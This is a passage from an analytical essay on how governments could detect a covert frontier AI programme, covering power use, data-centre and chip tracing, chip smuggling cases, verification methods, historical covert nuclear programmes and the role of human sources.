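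Electricity records can reveal a customer who uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. Most businesses do not, but cryptocurrency mines do, and the US government has counted 137 of them in the United States alone. A rival would also have to steal the records, since a state with a secret programme would not hand them over. Such a state could also generate its own power, for example with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

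Even a complete list of large data centres would leave a rival with a long search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts worldwide. Suppose there are 1,000, and one of them houses a secret AI programme. A test that flags a secret site 90 per cent of the time, and an ordinary one only 5 per cent of the time, would flag about 50 innocent sites. The chance that any flagged site was the right one would be:

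0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

That is less than 2 per cent. These error rates are invented, but an informant who could name the site would save the rival a lot of work.

### Chips and money

Because few companies make advanced AI chips, an outsider can also try to trace the chips from the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would identify many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones.

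The smuggling of American chips into China is a useful test of what financial and trade records can reveal, because the buyers had good reason to hide. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), written for C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, maps the routes using Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans and other documents, and found projects worth about $3.2 billion tied to restricted Nvidia chips. Many of the buyers were universities and bodies backed by local governments, which leave public records of what they buy, but a secret military project would not publish a tender.

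Smugglers also falsify the records. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, describes sellers who used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. Much of this was known only because the sellers had talked to reporters.

Records and people can each supply part of the evidence, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. A shortfall like this can suggest that chips are missing, but not who has them or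 what they are computing.

The wider role of the Chinese state came out through people. In November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years helping companies obtain restricted chips. The reporters relied on interviews with serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, according to Faisal (2026) in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*.

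Counting chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Finished models may also contain evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of restricted chips in Chinese models. But outsiders can only examine models they can obtain, and a covert lead would normally depend on an unreleased one.

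### A secret model in a known data centre

All these methods are meant to find hidden computing. A company that openly runs enormous data centres does not need hidden computing, because it can train and use a secret model on chips that everyone knows it has.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images for cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. This identifies the owner but not necessarily the user, because Amazon rents computing to other companies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

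Even someone who knew which company was using a data centre would learn little about a secret project there. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so a project using 50,000 would have needed less than 5 per cent of them. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish that from ordinary research or a week of high customer demand.

A company's accounts and job advertisements might offer better clues. If it spent much more on computing than its sales and announced products could explain, investors might wonder what the rest was for. If it also stopped recruiting researchers while its computing kept growing, they might guess that AI had taken over the research. But AI companies routinely spend heavily on experiments that fail, and a company that wanted to hide its success could keep advertising jobs. Until the company used its lead in a way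 that outsiders noticed, the main risks of exposure would be people and network theft.

### How much computing could China hide?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. One of its supplements estimates how much of the world's AI computing China could secretly set aside before such a deal, with an 80 per cent chance that the share is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent.

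The scenario assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be equivalent to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100s. At the H100's efficiency, those chips would need 200 to 2,800 megawatts. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, chips from 2028 would need about 12 to 167 megawatts for the same computing power. The smallest hidden stock would then be close to the limit of Clymer's program if all the chips were at one site, and below that limit if China divided them among several.

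The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and hides the chips competently, and that the United States carries out the recommended policies well. It also counts chips as hidden unless the United States has unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might strongly suspect that China had a secret project and still be unable to prove it.

The authors remain very uncertain about all this. They had different intuitions while writing the scenario, and they think further work could improve the analysis a lot. The scope of the estimate is also somewhat unclear. One of them described the central figure, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as not yet allowing for detection, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on what the United States can prove.

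Hidden chips would not necessarily produce a lead. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses about 100 million for AI research. The project could get ahead only if the deal held everyone else back or the project had much better methods. The authors think a project of this size would very likely be discovered eventually. One critic puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 per cent, but does not explain the number. That estimate assumes a world that had taken the danger seriously enough to dismantle its chip industry.

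### How researchers rank human sources

Baker and Scher both favour human sources, for somewhat different reasons. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an AI agreement, any of which might be enough if governments implemented it fully. Three involve watching the chips: security features built into them, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not rank the six, but they treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. They consider the human methods the closest to being ready, but say it is unclear how well these would work.

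Without a treaty, a government looking for a rival's covert lead could not install monitoring devices in the rival's data centres or demand interviews. It would have to rely on national intelligence and on insiders who came forward. Baker and colleagues count intercepts and hacking as part of national intelligence, so the government would not depend on people alone.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his measures against covert projects, with intelligence gathering second, ahead of interviews and searches. He points out that data centres and chips are the only things AI research needs that leave much of a physical footprint. But because he ranks measures by their drawbacks as well as their benefits, a whistleblower hotline could come first because it is cheap and intrudes on few people, even if satellites are more likely to find the project.

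*How to Catch a GPU* relies more on physical evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellites as the main way to find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and whistleblowers as a useful addition when the owner is trying to hide. They also point out that smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources are scarcer where satellite images are less useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more optimistic about human sources, because even a compartmentalised state project involves many people who could disclose it.

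Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers. Only two, both of which Scher helped to write, include monitoring where researchers work. The field has not settled on one best method, and nobody has tried any of these methods on a real covert AI programme.

### Four covert nuclear programmes

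Secret nuclear sites offer some evidence of how these methods work in practice, because governments and inspectors later established what most of the sites were for.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began to enrich uranium in secret. Western governments discovered part of this programme because Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts abroad. They missed the main part, which used calutrons, electromagnetic machines like those at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, but they checked only what Iraq had declared. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

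The calutrons came to light after the war, when an Iraqi defector described them to the Americans. In June 1991 inspectors photographed some of the equipment on lorries leaving a military site near Falluja, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel. People and inspections did expose the programme, but only after thousands of Iraqis had worked on it for most of a decade. No insider had revealed the calutrons before the war.

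Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described it at a press conference in Washington. The group credited its sources inside Iran, though some people suspect that an intelligence service gave it the information. American intelligence was reportedly already watching the site. The exiles thought it was for making nuclear fuel, but that December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images and identified it as an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges in February 2003. People made the site public, but American intelligence may have first learned of it from images, intercepts or spies.

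Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. American officials said they had followed the project for several years but had become confident only that year that it was an enrichment plant. Satellite images showed the tunnels but not what they were for. The officials cited several kinds of intelligence but did not say which had settled the question, so outsiders cannot tell how much a spy contributed.

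At Al Kibar in eastern Syria, American analysts had seen a large, square building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Syria had disguised the shape of the reactor inside with false walls and a false roof. The decisive evidence was a set of photographs taken inside the building, which Israel obtained in 2007 and which showed a reactor much like the North Korean one at Yongbyon. The most detailed accounts say that Israeli agents stole the pictures by copying them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. Israel bombed the site that September, and in 2008 inspectors found particles of processed uranium there.

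Images contributed to at least three of these discoveries, but overhead pictures alone don't seem to have revealed a secret building's purpose in any of them. Identifying the purpose took a defector in Iraq, stolen photographs in Syria and a combination of sources in Iran. South Africa's test site was easier to recognise, because a deep desert shaft surrounded by instruments has few innocent uses. Images should be even less conclusive for AI than they were for uranium enrichment, because data centres are built for so many ordinary purposes.

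The four cases only moderately support the claim that a human source would expose the lead first. They may also make every detection method look more effective than it is, because they can't include sites that nobody discovered.

### Flerov and the missing papers

One of the best-known clues to the Manhattan Project was an absence of published research. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flerov went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and the leading physicists in the field seemed to have stopped writing about it.

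Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy, which American physicists had organised themselves in 1940 by persuading journals to hold back sensitive papers. But he could not tell from the journals' silence how far the Americans had got, and their first reactor did not run until that December.

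Flerov's letter was not the first warning, since Soviet intelligence already had reports about the bomb from Cairncross and others. Historians disagree about how much the letter influenced Stalin. It was valuable mainly as independent evidence. Beria feared that his spies' reports were a trick, but British intelligence could hardly have staged what Flerov noticed, which was that dozens of American physicists had stopped publishing.

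Flerov's method of looking for missing publications would reveal little about the leading AI companies, which have published much less about their best models since 2020. A state programme that recruited from universities would be easier to spot. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that relatively few people have the skills to work at the frontier. If 460 of them stopped publishing, left their jobs and missed the usual conferences within a few months, software that tracked papers and employment records could detect the change. Many researchers stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as taking a job in industry, so a pattern across the group would be stronger evidence than any one person's absence. A careful state could make the pattern harder to detect by having its recruits go on publishing minor papers, or by taking over a company's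 existing team.

### When are people the likeliest route?

If a company hides its lead inside data centres it runs openly, insiders and spies are the most likely to expose it, because several hundred people may know the secret and satellites and chip counts reveal almost nothing. Network intrusion is the next most likely source. A hacker who reads researchers' messages could learn as much as a spy, probably with less risk, so we can be much less confident that a person would expose the lead before a hacker than before a satellite. A state programme that rents space in an existing government data centre is in a similar position, though its security is better and perhaps fewer people know.

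If a state builds a large new site, physical traces would probably give the programme away first. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s is hard to conceal, and a rival may notice the construction, the chip purchases or the missing researchers before it finds a willing informant. Those signs might be enough to reveal that the programme exists, but they would not show whether it had succeeded. The rival would probably need a spy or stolen files to learn that.

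A breakthrough by a handful of researchers with a few chips might go undetected, because they would have no distinctive building and few colleagues who could betray them. Their lead might well end when somebody else has the same idea, as GCHQ's did.

Automation could make people less likely to expose even a large programme. Suppose a state had 50 people who knew the secret, working with AI systems on 100,000 H100-equivalents at a new site. The chance of at least one spy in two years would be about 10 per cent at the Los Alamos rate, but only 0.2 per cent at the Bletchley Park rate. Cutting the staff further would reduce those figures, but the chips would still need power and cooling, and a rival's satellites could still see the site.
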